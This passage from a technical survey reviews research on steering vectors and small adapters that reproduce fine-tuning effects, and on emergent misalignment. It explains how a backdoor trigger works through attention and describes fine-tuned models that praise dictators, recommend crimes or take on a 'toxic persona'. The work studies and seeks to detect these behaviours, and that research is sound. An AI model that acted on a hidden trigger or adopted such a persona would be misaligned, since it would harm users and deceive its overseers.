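In the comparison by Morris and colleagues, the training data also differed between the two methods. GRPO learned from the model's own answers, while supervised fine-tuning used solutions the model had not written. They acknowledge that the results might differ with the model's own outputs, and two later experiments suggest that the source of the training text matters. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first trained a large adapter with reinforcement learning. They then trained a TinyLoRA version to match its predictions, token by token, on text that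 the TinyLoRA model had generated. On mathematics, this gave training rewards about 10 per cent higher than direct reinforcement learning with TinyLoRA. After compression, the tiny adapters kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of ordinary ones in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

Detailed supervision can work in a tiny adapter, at least when the teacher is a version of the same model that reinforcement learning has already improved. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one constant vector per layer to imitate such a teacher, and the vectors recovered over 85 per cent of the teacher's improvement on most tasks. This worked even on text the teacher had written, so the student did not have to generate its own examples. Performance fell sharply with teachers trained in other ways. Cai and colleagues attribute this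 to the larger distance between those teachers' behaviour and the student's, which requires corrections that vary more with the input.

Training on the model's own answers doesn't entirely remove reinforcement learning's advantage, however. Chaudhry fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers and compared this with GRPO on the same problems. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on the test set. Where the gap was largest, drawing new answers in three rounds as the model improved closed about 30 per cent of it. GRPO drew new answers 300 times and also learned from wrong ones, so either difference could explain the rest. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), training models to reason more briefly worked with fresh samples but substantially reduced accuracy without them.

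These results suggest that a tiny update can teach a model any behaviour close to what it already does, and that reinforcement learning tends to aim for such behaviour. The amount of information in each example explains at most part of the results.

### Training only steering vectors

Adding a constant vector in each layer is a simpler change than TinyLoRA's, though it takes more numbers to specify. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector at the end of each layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 in total.

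The table shows accuracy for models trained and tested on the same benchmark. Each cell gives the result before training, with steering vectors, and with full fine-tuning.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 / 73.8 / 78.9 | 1.5 / 51.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3 / 79.9 / 86.5 | 28.7 / 65.3 / 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 / 70.4 / 76.5 | 0.8 / 22.1 / 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 / 87.2 / 87.2 | 32.5 / 50.8 / 52.4 |

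In seven of the eight cases, the vectors recovered between 80 and 100 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning, and in the other they exceeded it. Scores near zero before training probably mean the model didn't put its answers in the required box, so part of the gain again comes from learning the format. On GSM8K, the vectors fell short of full fine-tuning in three models, and rank-4 adapters closed between 52 and 84 per cent of the gap. As in the comparison by Adila and colleagues, either input-dependent shifts or extra trained numbers could explain the adapters' advantage.

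A later study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), used six harder benchmarks and sampled answers in proportion to the model's probabilities. Training vectors at every layer raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 14.3 to 42.9 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent for full fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it raised accuracy from 11.7 to 25.8 per cent, compared with 26.4 per cent for full fine-tuning.

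By this measure the vectors recovered about 96 per cent of the gain in both models, but some of that gain came from making the output less random. Greedy decoding without any training raised Llama's score from 11.7 to 21.5. When greedy decoding was used both before and after training, the vectors raised Qwen's score from 24.8 to 42.6 and full fine-tuning raised it to 46.0, so the vectors recovered 84 per cent of the gain.

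### Single layers and late layers

Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen, most layers gave between 35 and 40 per cent accuracy. The best gave 40.1 per cent, achieving 87 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning, and the last gave only 29.4 per cent. In Llama, the best layer gave 24.7 per cent and the last gave 14.7 per cent.

The last layer's vector is the easiest to interpret because it affects the choice of the next token almost directly. In Qwen, it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Sinii and colleagues tested this by adding "To" to the end of each prompt without training the model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. The equivalent word in Llama was "Step". The vector adds the same shift at every token, but its visible effect is mostly on the first, where a small shift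 can change which word the model chooses.

The vector one layer earlier also favoured "To", but it promoted line breaks, the symbols that begin Python comments, and words such as "calculations" over "solution" as well. Most of its effect passed through the final layer's MLP rather than through changes in attention. A vector inserted after the final layer's attention step worked about as well.

Vectors trained at different layers do not seem to be copies of one another. A shift from an early layer became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers as it passed through the model. Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at two middle layers, requiring them to be orthogonal to the originals, and neither worked as well.

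Cai and colleagues trained vectors at several layers together and found that several different sets worked, as several different directions can for refusal. They trained eight sets in sequence on science questions, each orthogonal to all the earlier sets at every layer, and tested each set alone. The first reached 67.5 per cent accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0. Sinii and colleagues found less flexibility, but the results may not conflict because the model, task and training method all differed.

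Constant vectors also worked poorly near the output in experiments by Cai and colleagues. Letting each vector's strength vary with the token improved results at all four late layers they tested, and a constant vector with the same number of trained parameters did not improve them as much. Few nonlinear steps remain after these layers to make a constant shift's effect depend on context, so the update itself may have to vary with context.

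### Few numbers do not mean one feature

The number of values that training can adjust, called the degrees of freedom, is different from the number of directions in which activations move. A steering vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 degrees of freedom but shifts that layer's output along a single direction. A TinyLoRA adapter with one trained number has one degree of freedom, but if it applies a rank-two update to each of the 224 matrices in the attention and MLP layers, that number controls up to 448 write directions.

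For example, suppose the update to one matrix makes a model write out more steps, and the update to another makes it put the final answer in a box. If both updates depend on the same number, raising it strengthens both behaviors in a fixed ratio. Adjusting that number in training may improve the model's score, but the two behaviors could still rely on separate features.

The mixed effects of Qwen's second-to-last vector suggest that even a single direction at a single layer may not correspond to one feature. Counting trained numbers also leaves out the information in TinyLoRA's frozen parts, since its 13 trained numbers specify an update only when combined with the singular vectors of the original weights and a set of random matrices.

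Success with a small update also doesn't show what unrestricted training does. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes adapters with 0.3 to 0.5 per cent as many parameters as the model. After training on 100 problems to imitate a model improved by reinforcement learning, they matched its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 in all four pairs of models tested. The paper concludes that such an adapter captures the whole change in the model's behaviour, but equal accuracy on two benchmarks isn't enough to show this, because two models can solve equally many problems while making different mistakes or using different internal steps.

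One reason to expect a difference is that TinyLoRA's weight updates are dense and have rank two, whereas the unrestricted updates Mukherjee and colleagues measured were sparser and had a much higher effective rank.

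## Replacing a finished fine-tune with constant vectors

Steering vectors trained from scratch can come close to full fine-tuning on mathematics, but they may work differently from the weight changes that fine-tuning makes. A more direct test is to take an already fine-tuned model and look for fixed vectors that make the original model behave like it. If such vectors exist, the behaviour does not require the input-dependent factor aᵀx.

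### Adapters that write along one line

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, applied this test to a surprising kind of generalisation. After fine-tuning on examples that each give a small clue to some hidden fact, a model can sometimes state the fact, although no example contained it. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on four tasks of this kind:

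- Risk preference: the examples always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, without labelling it. The test asks the model to describe its own attitude to risk.
- Hidden functions: the examples give inputs and outputs of a function such as 3x + 2 under a random six-letter name. The test asks what the function does.
- Hidden cities: the examples give distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities. The test asks which city it is, along with other facts about it.
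- A backdoor: the examples choose the risky option if the prompt contains a trigger and the safe one otherwise. The test asks the model whether it has a backdoor.

The adapters had rank 64 and covered only MLP matrices. An adapter on one well-chosen matrix did at least as well as adapters in every layer, except on the backdoor, where every method failed the test. On the functions and cities, the all-layer adapters almost completely failed the test, probably because they overfitted the training examples.

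Wang and colleagues then examined the vectors that the single-layer adapters add to the model's activations, using 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. In the first three tasks, nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, even though the adapters had rank 64. These adapters therefore moved activations along almost a single line, even on text unrelated to their training.

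This doesn't yet show that the shift is constant. Cosine similarity ignores length, and the comparison also ignored sign, so the shift could still vary widely in size, or even reverse direction, between tokens.

### Replacing the adapters

To test for a constant shift, Wang and colleagues extracted one vector from each adapter's outputs, using either the average direction or the first principal component (the direction along which the outputs vary most). They set the vector's length to the adapter's average shift along that direction. On the functions task, extracted vectors matched the adapters in some early layers, but overall they were less reliable and generalised less well.

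Vectors trained directly on the same examples did as well as the adapters or better on all three tasks. But the researchers chose where to add them, using only the last token before the answer in the risk task and only the tokens of the code name in the other two. A weight update would have to detect the code name through its read direction, so choosing the tokens in advance replaced some of the detection that aᵀx would otherwise perform.

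*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to writing insecure code and to a game in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word. They used rank-one adapters on a single matrix, so the main question is whether a fixed strength is good enough. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model showed awareness of its trained behaviour.

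| Trained behaviour | Adapter | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | 85 | 76 | 87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 66 | 64 | 66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 56 | 53 | 61 |

Vectors from the wrong task serve as a control. Those for risky choices scored only 18 to 22 per cent on questions about insecure code, and those for insecure code scored 10 or 11 per cent on questions about risk.

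Extracting a working vector is not always possible. Ward and colleagues tried to steer with directions from their rank-one reasoning adapter and got inconclusive results. They saw noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation strength, where the model often wrote "Wait" and backtracked. The adapter has 448 components, so any one direction may contribute little by itself.

### How a fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour

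In the backdoor task, the model should take risks only when a trigger is present. Wang and colleagues found that adding one vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was there, gave nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. This is surprising because the task seems to need an update that responds to the input.

They suggest that the condition comes from attention. In an attention layer, each token has a query vector, which the layer compares with the key vectors of earlier tokens to score them. The higher a token's score, the more information the layer copies from that token's value vector. Adding a steering vector at the last token changes that token's query. If the new query matches the trigger's key, the layer will copy more information from the trigger to the last token whenever the trigger is present.

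For example, suppose a prompt has ten tokens, all with a score of 0, so each gets a weight of 0.1. One of them is the trigger, whose value pushes the answer towards risk by 1 unit, while the other values have no effect. If the steering vector raises the trigger's score to 4, its weight becomes e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 0.86, and the push towards risk rises from 0.1 to 0.86. In a prompt without the trigger, all the scores stay at 0 and there is no push before or after steering.

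To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those of the original model. Doing this at every layer stopped the backdoor from working, as predicted, though they call the evidence preliminary. The vector also reproduced only some of the effects they were looking for. Both the vector and the adapter made the model less accurate when asked whether it had a backdoor.

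### Different vectors for the same behaviour

Wang and colleagues trained a vector for the same hidden function five times with different random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity to one another. They also differed from the most obvious candidate, the activation for the real function's name minus the activation for its code name. That difference vector also worked well in early layers. So a trained vector can show that a constant shift is enough, but not which direction the fine-tune uses.

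Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical explanation. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of rates at which the scores change with the activation. If J sends some other vector v₀ to zero, then

```
J(v + v₀)  =  Jv + Jv₀  =  Jv
```

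and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. This is why (2, 0) and (0, 2) were interchangeable in the simplified model of refusal: their difference, (−2, 2), doesn't change the sum that triggers a refusal.

The proof has a gap because J varies with the prompt. Two vectors are equivalent in general only if J sends their difference to zero for every prompt, and the proof doesn't establish that such a difference exists. An approximate version may still hold for the prompts that matter in practice.

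Their experiments are suggestive but not decisive. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector barely changed its effect on traits such as politeness, but random directions usually do little anyway. Vectors from two extraction methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the resulting texts differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. This test compares the vectors only with each other, so the differences would also be small if neither vector had much effect.

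Bozoukov and colleagues found cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19 when comparing vectors from the risk task with vectors from the insecure-code task, and concluded that the model represents the two behaviours separately. These low similarities are weak evidence if two vectors for the same task can be just as dissimilar. It is more convincing that each task's vectors didn't work on the other task.

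### Eight image and video generators

All the fine-tunes discussed so far were low-rank adapters. Meral, Oktay and colleagues also tested models in which training could change every weight, in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026). They studied diffusion transformers, which turn random noise into an image or video over a series of steps. At each step the model predicts a velocity, which determines how to move the noisy image closer to a finished one.

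Other developers had improved these models with reinforcement learning. Some rewards measured whether the image contained the requested text or objects, and others came from models that predict human preferences. These skills depend on the prompt, so they might be expected to need changes that vary with the input.

Meral and colleagues froze the original model and added a trainable vector to the output of each block, the diffusion transformer's equivalent of a layer.

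1. They generated images with the reinforcement-learned model and added noise to them.
2. They gave each noisy image and its prompt to both the reinforcement-learned model and the original model with the vectors added.
3. They adjusted the vectors to minimise the average squared difference between the two predicted velocities:

```
minimise over s:   average of ‖ v(original + s) − v(reinforcement-learned) ‖²
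```

The fitting did not use the reward, and the resulting vectors were the same for every prompt, token and random seed. The table shows the percentage of the reward gain they recovered and, for comparison, the result of adding the average difference between the two models' activations.

| Original model | Reward | Weights trained | Average difference | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore (preference) | Adapter | 61.0 | 90.8 |
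| SD3.5-M | PickScore, no penalty for drift | Adapter | 70.8 | 95.2 |
| SD3.5-M | Text rendering | Adapter | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| SD3.5-M | Requested objects | Adapter | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | Adapter | 64.7 | 90.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 (preference) | All | 79.0 | 96.3 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | HPSv3 (preference) | Adapter | 59.3 | 111.9 |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Visual puzzles | All | 60.8 | 89.8 |

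The two full fine-tunes are the most direct evidence that constant vectors can replace an unrestricted update. One had the highest recovery of any image model. The estimate for the other is less certain, with a 95 per cent interval from 76 to 106. The Wan2.1 vectors could exceed the original gain because they were fitted to match velocities, not rewards, so the remaining mismatch could raise the reward by chance. Only the two video models, out of six candidates, had a clear improvement to reproduce.

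The vectors can achieve a high reward without copying the fine-tuned model exactly. In SD3.5-M, they closed 88 per cent of the squared velocity gap for PickScore and 69 per cent for text rendering. They also reproduced side effects that were not part of the reward. Images from the PickScore model had 55.0 per cent of the original model's colour variation, and those from the steered model had 54.2 per cent. The diversity of images for a given prompt fell to 51.7 and 52.2 per cent of the original, respectively.

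The vectors also helped with many of the same prompts as reinforcement learning. On text rendering, they succeeded in 75 per cent of the cases that the original model failed and the reinforcement-learned model solved. With a different random seed, the reinforcement-learned model succeeded in 72 per cent of these cases.

### Controls and limits

When Meral and colleagues replaced the PickScore vectors with random vectors of equal length, the score fell by 4.70 points instead of rising by 1.42. The direction clearly matters, but this control is a weak comparison because the random vectors badly damaged the images.

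In a more informative control, the researchers replaced half of each trained adapter, its output factor, with random numbers, scaled so that the effect on the model's velocity was roughly as large as before. They then fitted constant vectors to the resulting models. The vectors reduced the velocity error by 44 per cent for the randomised PickScore adapter and 33 per cent for the randomised text adapter, compared with 87 and 69 per cent for the trained versions. Constant vectors can therefore imitate part of even a randomised update, but they imitated the trained updates about twice as well.

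Making the shifts depend on the input helped little at this parameter count. In six of seven comparisons, there was no detectable difference between the constant vectors and an adapter with the same number of trainable parameters. In Wan2.1, the adapter recovered only 69.7 per cent of the gain.

The vectors can also be learned without a finished fine-tune to copy. Meral and colleagues trained them from zero in SD3.5-M with reinforcement learning, and the vectors achieved 103.6 per cent of the earlier gain on PickScore and 104.6 per cent on text rendering. In a study, 25 raters preferred the resulting images to the original model's in 62 to 65 per cent of comparisons, and liked them about as much as images from the models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

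Supervised fine-tuning was harder to replace. When an adapter had been trained to make FLUX.1-dev draw one of six invented people, constant vectors recovered 68 to 83 per cent of the improvement in facial likeness, while adapters of the same size recovered 81 to 91 per cent. With other new subjects, the vectors captured the general appearance but lost details such as the painted face of a toy cat. This fits the idea that constant vectors mainly bring out abilities the model already has. However, the eight reinforcement-learning models were all trained with the same broad family of methods, so their results may not extend to other ways of optimising a reward.

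### How one shift suits every prompt

A constant vector contains no information about what a prompt asks for, so the frozen model must supply it. In SD3.5-M, image tokens and text tokens attend to each other, and Meral and colleagues worked out what happens if every text token's key shifts by the same vector. Let m be the share of its attention that an image token gives to the text, q its query, δ the shift in the keys and d the number of entries in each key. The new share m′ satisfies

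```
m′/(1 − m′)  =  [m/(1 − m)] × exp(qᵀδ/√d)
```

The shift δ is constant, but its effect depends on q. Suppose two image tokens each give 20 per cent of their attention to the text, and qᵀδ/√d is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The shift raises the first token's share to 40 per cent and lowers the second's to 8 per cent. The information each token receives from the text still depends on the words in the prompt, so the same shift can help the model render different phrases. The formula is a simplification, because normalisation steps in the real model also make the shift vary between tokens.

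The formula relies on image tokens dividing their attention between text and image. If they can attend only to text, the same factor multiplies every text token's weight and cancels out. Wan2.1 has text-only attention layers like this, and adding a constant only to the input of the keys in those layers recovered about 1 per cent of the reward gain.

To check this route in SD3.5-M, the researchers made image tokens attend to the text keys and values of the unmodified model while leaving everything else steered. This left 20.5 per cent of the text-rendering gain and 10.5 per cent of the PickScore gain. The same replacement in the reinforcement-learned models left 26.4 and 24.5 per cent, so both kinds of model depend heavily on what image tokens receive from the text.

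### Many vectors, and not the average change

The replacement uses 188 constant vectors, so these results do not reduce reinforcement learning to one direction. SD3.5-M has 47 block outputs, counting text and image separately, and each gets four vectors. The model runs both with and without the prompt at each step, and each of these runs has separate vectors for the early and late steps. Together, the vectors contain 288,768 trainable numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the adapter they replace.

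A much smaller set of vectors also worked fairly well. Meral and colleagues kept only the vectors for text tokens, early steps and the run that uses the prompt, which still left one vector for each of 23 blocks. After refitting, these vectors recovered 89.5 per cent of the text-rendering gain and 73.7 per cent of the PickScore gain. No small group of blocks produced the whole effect. On text rendering, the first eight blocks' vectors alone gave about half of the full set's gain, and the next eight alone gave about 60 per cent.

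The fitted vectors also do not summarize how training changed the activations. For text rendering, the researchers split them into a part along the average activation difference and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part alone gave 96 per cent of the fitted vectors' gain, and the part along the average gave 24 per cent. The two can add up to more than 100 per cent because later layers are nonlinear. For PickScore, by contrast, the part along the average gave 65 per cent of the gain and the perpendicular part 38 per cent, and the average difference worked much better once the researchers increased its length.

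Fitting from different starting points again led to different vectors. For text rendering, vectors that started at zero and vectors that started at the average difference produced nearly equal gains, but their cosine similarity was only 0.33.

Nor does the success of constant vectors mean that the weight update has low rank. When Meral and colleagues cut the adapters down to rank one, they kept only 43.1 per cent of the PickScore gain and 62.8 per cent of the text-rendering gain, far less than the constant vectors recovered. Simple algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose an update to one matrix has two components and shifts the output by

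```
b₁(a₁ᵀx) + b₂(a₂ᵀx)
```

If a₁ᵀx is always 3 and a₂ᵀx is always 2, the update adds 3b₁ + 2b₂ to every output. A single constant vector reproduces this shift exactly, although the update has rank two. Cutting the update to rank one would lose part of the shift.

### Reproducing an effect and identifying its mechanism

A vector can reproduce an effect of fine-tuning in the original model even if the fine-tuned model produces that effect differently. In text rendering, for example, the most useful part of the vectors that Meral and colleagues fitted was almost absent from the average change that training had made. They do not claim that the models trained with reinforcement learning depend on these vectors.

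Evidence about mechanism has to come from interventions on the fine-tuned model itself. The most informative intervention in this study replaced the text-rendering model's text keys and values with those from the original model, and the model kept 26.4 per cent of its gain. It kept 95.2 per cent when the replacements came from the original model plus the text-rendering vectors. Using the PickScore vectors instead restored the gain only to 44.0 per cent, so the result was not due to steering in general.

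This suggests that the vectors and the weight update make functionally similar changes to the information passed from the text to the image. They may do so in different ways, since the swap replaces the keys and values but doesn't test how earlier layers computed them. The result covers only one model and one reward.

Another approach is to remove a direction from the fine-tuned model, as in the tests of refusal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, with directions they had found using text unrelated to the training data.

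### A constant shift on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues examined 33 narrow fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad advice, to prefer cats or to play a word-guessing game. For each fine-tune, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions.

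These averages often revealed the fine-tune's topic, although they should contain little information about the fine-tune if it affected only relevant inputs. When the researchers converted the averages into words, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant, depending on the model and the type of fine-tune. Adding the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text like its training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote what looked like the start of a baking manual.

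Minder and colleagues then gave the activation results to a language model and asked it to work out what each fine-tune was for. It identified the general purpose 91 per cent of the time after sending five more prompts to the models. Without the activation results, it did so only 39 per cent of the time with 50 prompts.

An average doesn't show that each text receives the same shift, so the researchers tested removing the shift. In models trained on false facts, they replaced the part of each activation along the average difference with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but it also did with control directions.

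Those controls were differences between pairs of the original model's activations. Minder and colleagues used them because a completely random direction may have little effect on later layers, which would make the comparison too easy. The chosen directions had a much larger effect on the training documents than the controls did, so the fine-tuned models were using the chosen directions.

Turning an average difference into words raises a problem similar to the one in the image models, because a vector's direction may not reveal its effect. One common method treats a middle-layer vector as if it were already at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds a version that first estimates how the vector would change the final residual stream, then converts that change into words.

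### Whether narrow data cause the shift

If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always making baking words more likely. The data contains no other topics on which this would raise the loss. The earlier gradient formula also leads us to expect this, since a change that helps on every example contributes to the average term δ̄x̄ᵀ. Adding unrelated text to the training data should weaken that term.

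Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the 40,000 documents used to teach false facts. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten documents made the traces left by the fine-tune much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the language model could no longer reliably identify the fine-tune's purpose. Mixing in ordinary text sometimes weakened the intended learning too. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed nearly all of the trace, but the model also learned less of the false information.

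Broader fine-tunes left weaker traces. The researchers compared three chat models with their base versions and found little or no readable shift, although they didn't have the original training data to check against. Models adapted to fields such as food or biomedical images showed faint traces. These results support the idea that narrow data cause most of the effect, and they limit what we can learn about ordinary fine-tuning from narrow test models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly argues that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret these test models.

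Minder and colleagues retrained three models with all weights free to change and found slightly stronger traces than with low-rank adapters, so the adapters are not the cause. Blocking the first five average-difference directions during training helped only modestly, so the models could apparently learn a similar bias in other directions.

However, a weaker trace doesn't necessarily mean a weaker behaviour. When the researchers mixed ordinary chat data into training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, the readable shift shrank, but the models remained broadly misaligned.

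## Misaligned fine-tunes that share a direction

Those bad-advice models show emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf recounts that a model trained this way may praise dictators and recommend crimes, but that the effect largely disappears if the training data present the same code as material for a security course.

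Fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on bad financial advice both produce misaligned models, so different kinds of bad data might all move activations in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues reported such a shared direction in 2025, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026). Later studies have found it for some kinds of training data but not for others.

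### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. In most studies, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes garbled text.

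The resulting rates depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The judge is also imperfect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between a judge's scores and human scores for 200 answers. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, but a difference between two conditions scored the same way in one study is more reliable.

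*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early usually prevented it and preserved over 90 per cent of performance on the intended task. Other researchers have produced the effect in much smaller models, so how often it appears must also depend on the data, the training settings or the scoring.

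### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect dataset caused broad misalignment, and the matching correct datasets did not.

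They compared the models' activations using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

```
x  ≈  z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + constant
```

Training adjusts the directions d so that the sum stays close to x even though nearly all the strengths z are zero. The list in this study had 2.1 million directions, of which 64 could be active at each token. Researchers call each entry a latent and interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most. They hope each latent corresponds to one feature, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

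Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, before any of the bad fine-tuning. They then searched for latents that control misalignment:

1. They measured how much each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts increased after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by this increase.
2. They took 1,000 candidates with large increases and added each one's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o.
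3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

The most powerful of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, ranked only tenth by its increase in activation. It activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to evade its rules by playing a role. Adding its direction to GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

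Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the characters who give such advice, because this reduces the loss, and the model would also show more of those characters' other behaviours. Their reinforcement learning experiment offers some support for this, because o3-mini, a reasoning model, also became misaligned when they rewarded it for incorrect answers, although it had no misaligned text to copy. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

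A shift along this direction doesn't always change behaviour. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the latent's activation rose substantially but measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The latent may therefore work as an early warning of misalignment.

The other nine latents are evidence against a single-direction account. Several respond to sarcasm, and one to descriptions of what not to do. Their directions are more similar to one another than those of random latents, but they are still distinct. The latents also differ in their effects. The toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a sarcasm latent made it give more false answers.

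Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and had a more active latent for sarcasm in fiction, than models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice. The insecure-code model mentioned control and privacy violations more often, while the advice models gave harmful advice more often. No model's pattern of behaviour matched the effects of any single latent.

### Single features in open models

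Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. They then selected 25 to 39 promising features per model by reading descriptions of what activates them, and added each feature's direction to a model trained on good advice.

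The table shows the highest misalignment rate from any of the three bad datasets and from any single feature, in per cent.

| Model | Bad fine-tuning | Adding one feature | Features that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 62.1 | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 35.0 | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7 | 16.3 | 5 of 25 |

The steering results were limited to at most 10 per cent incoherent answers, which the Llama and Qwen fine-tunes in the table exceeded. The steering rates are also the highest found across many features and strengths, tested on only eight questions with 30 answers each, so some of the top values may be partly luck. Even so, adding one direction can clearly make a model broadly misaligned.

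Vetter and colleagues also tested 50 random features per model, drawn from those whose activation had increased most. In the three models with reported averages, the best coherent rate averaged 0.2 per cent or less for random features and 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the selected ones. The random features are a stronger control than random directions because they had also shifted during bad fine-tuning. The results also mean that most features that shift do not cause misalignment by themselves.

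Different features produced different kinds of misalignment. On the same prompt, one feature in Gemma 2 led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to rigid rules about gender, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation. The strongest feature in Gemma 3 resembled OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature and made the model describe itself as a harmful assistant.

Features that caused misalignment didn't always control it in the fine-tuned models. Subtracting Gemma 2's worship feature reduced misalignment to about 1 per cent for all three datasets, but subtracting the strongest misalignment-causing features in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not work on every dataset. A direction that can produce a behaviour isn't necessarily the one that fine-tuning used, as with the constant vectors in the image models.

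Strengthening features that bad fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. In Llama, strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant reduced misalignment on the medical dataset from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty reduced it from 27.5 to 1.3 per cent. Bad fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken some features and strengthen others, and reversing either change can restore good behaviour.

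Vetter and colleagues then tried to activate these features through training. For each of 23 features, they fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 web documents that activated the feature most, and the feature's activation rose in 21 cases. In tests with three of the features, however, human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment. Question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same kind of material raised the misalignment rate to as much as 10.8 per cent. Misalignment may require the persona to become part of how the model answers users, not just more active.

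### What three bad-advice models share

Nadaf compared three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All three shifted the model's activations in nearly the same way. After Nadaf subtracted the part common to all activations, the similarity between the shifts averaged 0.90 and was between 0.84 and 0.94 in each of 24 layers. Adapters with random weights, matched to the real ones, had a similarity of 0.11.

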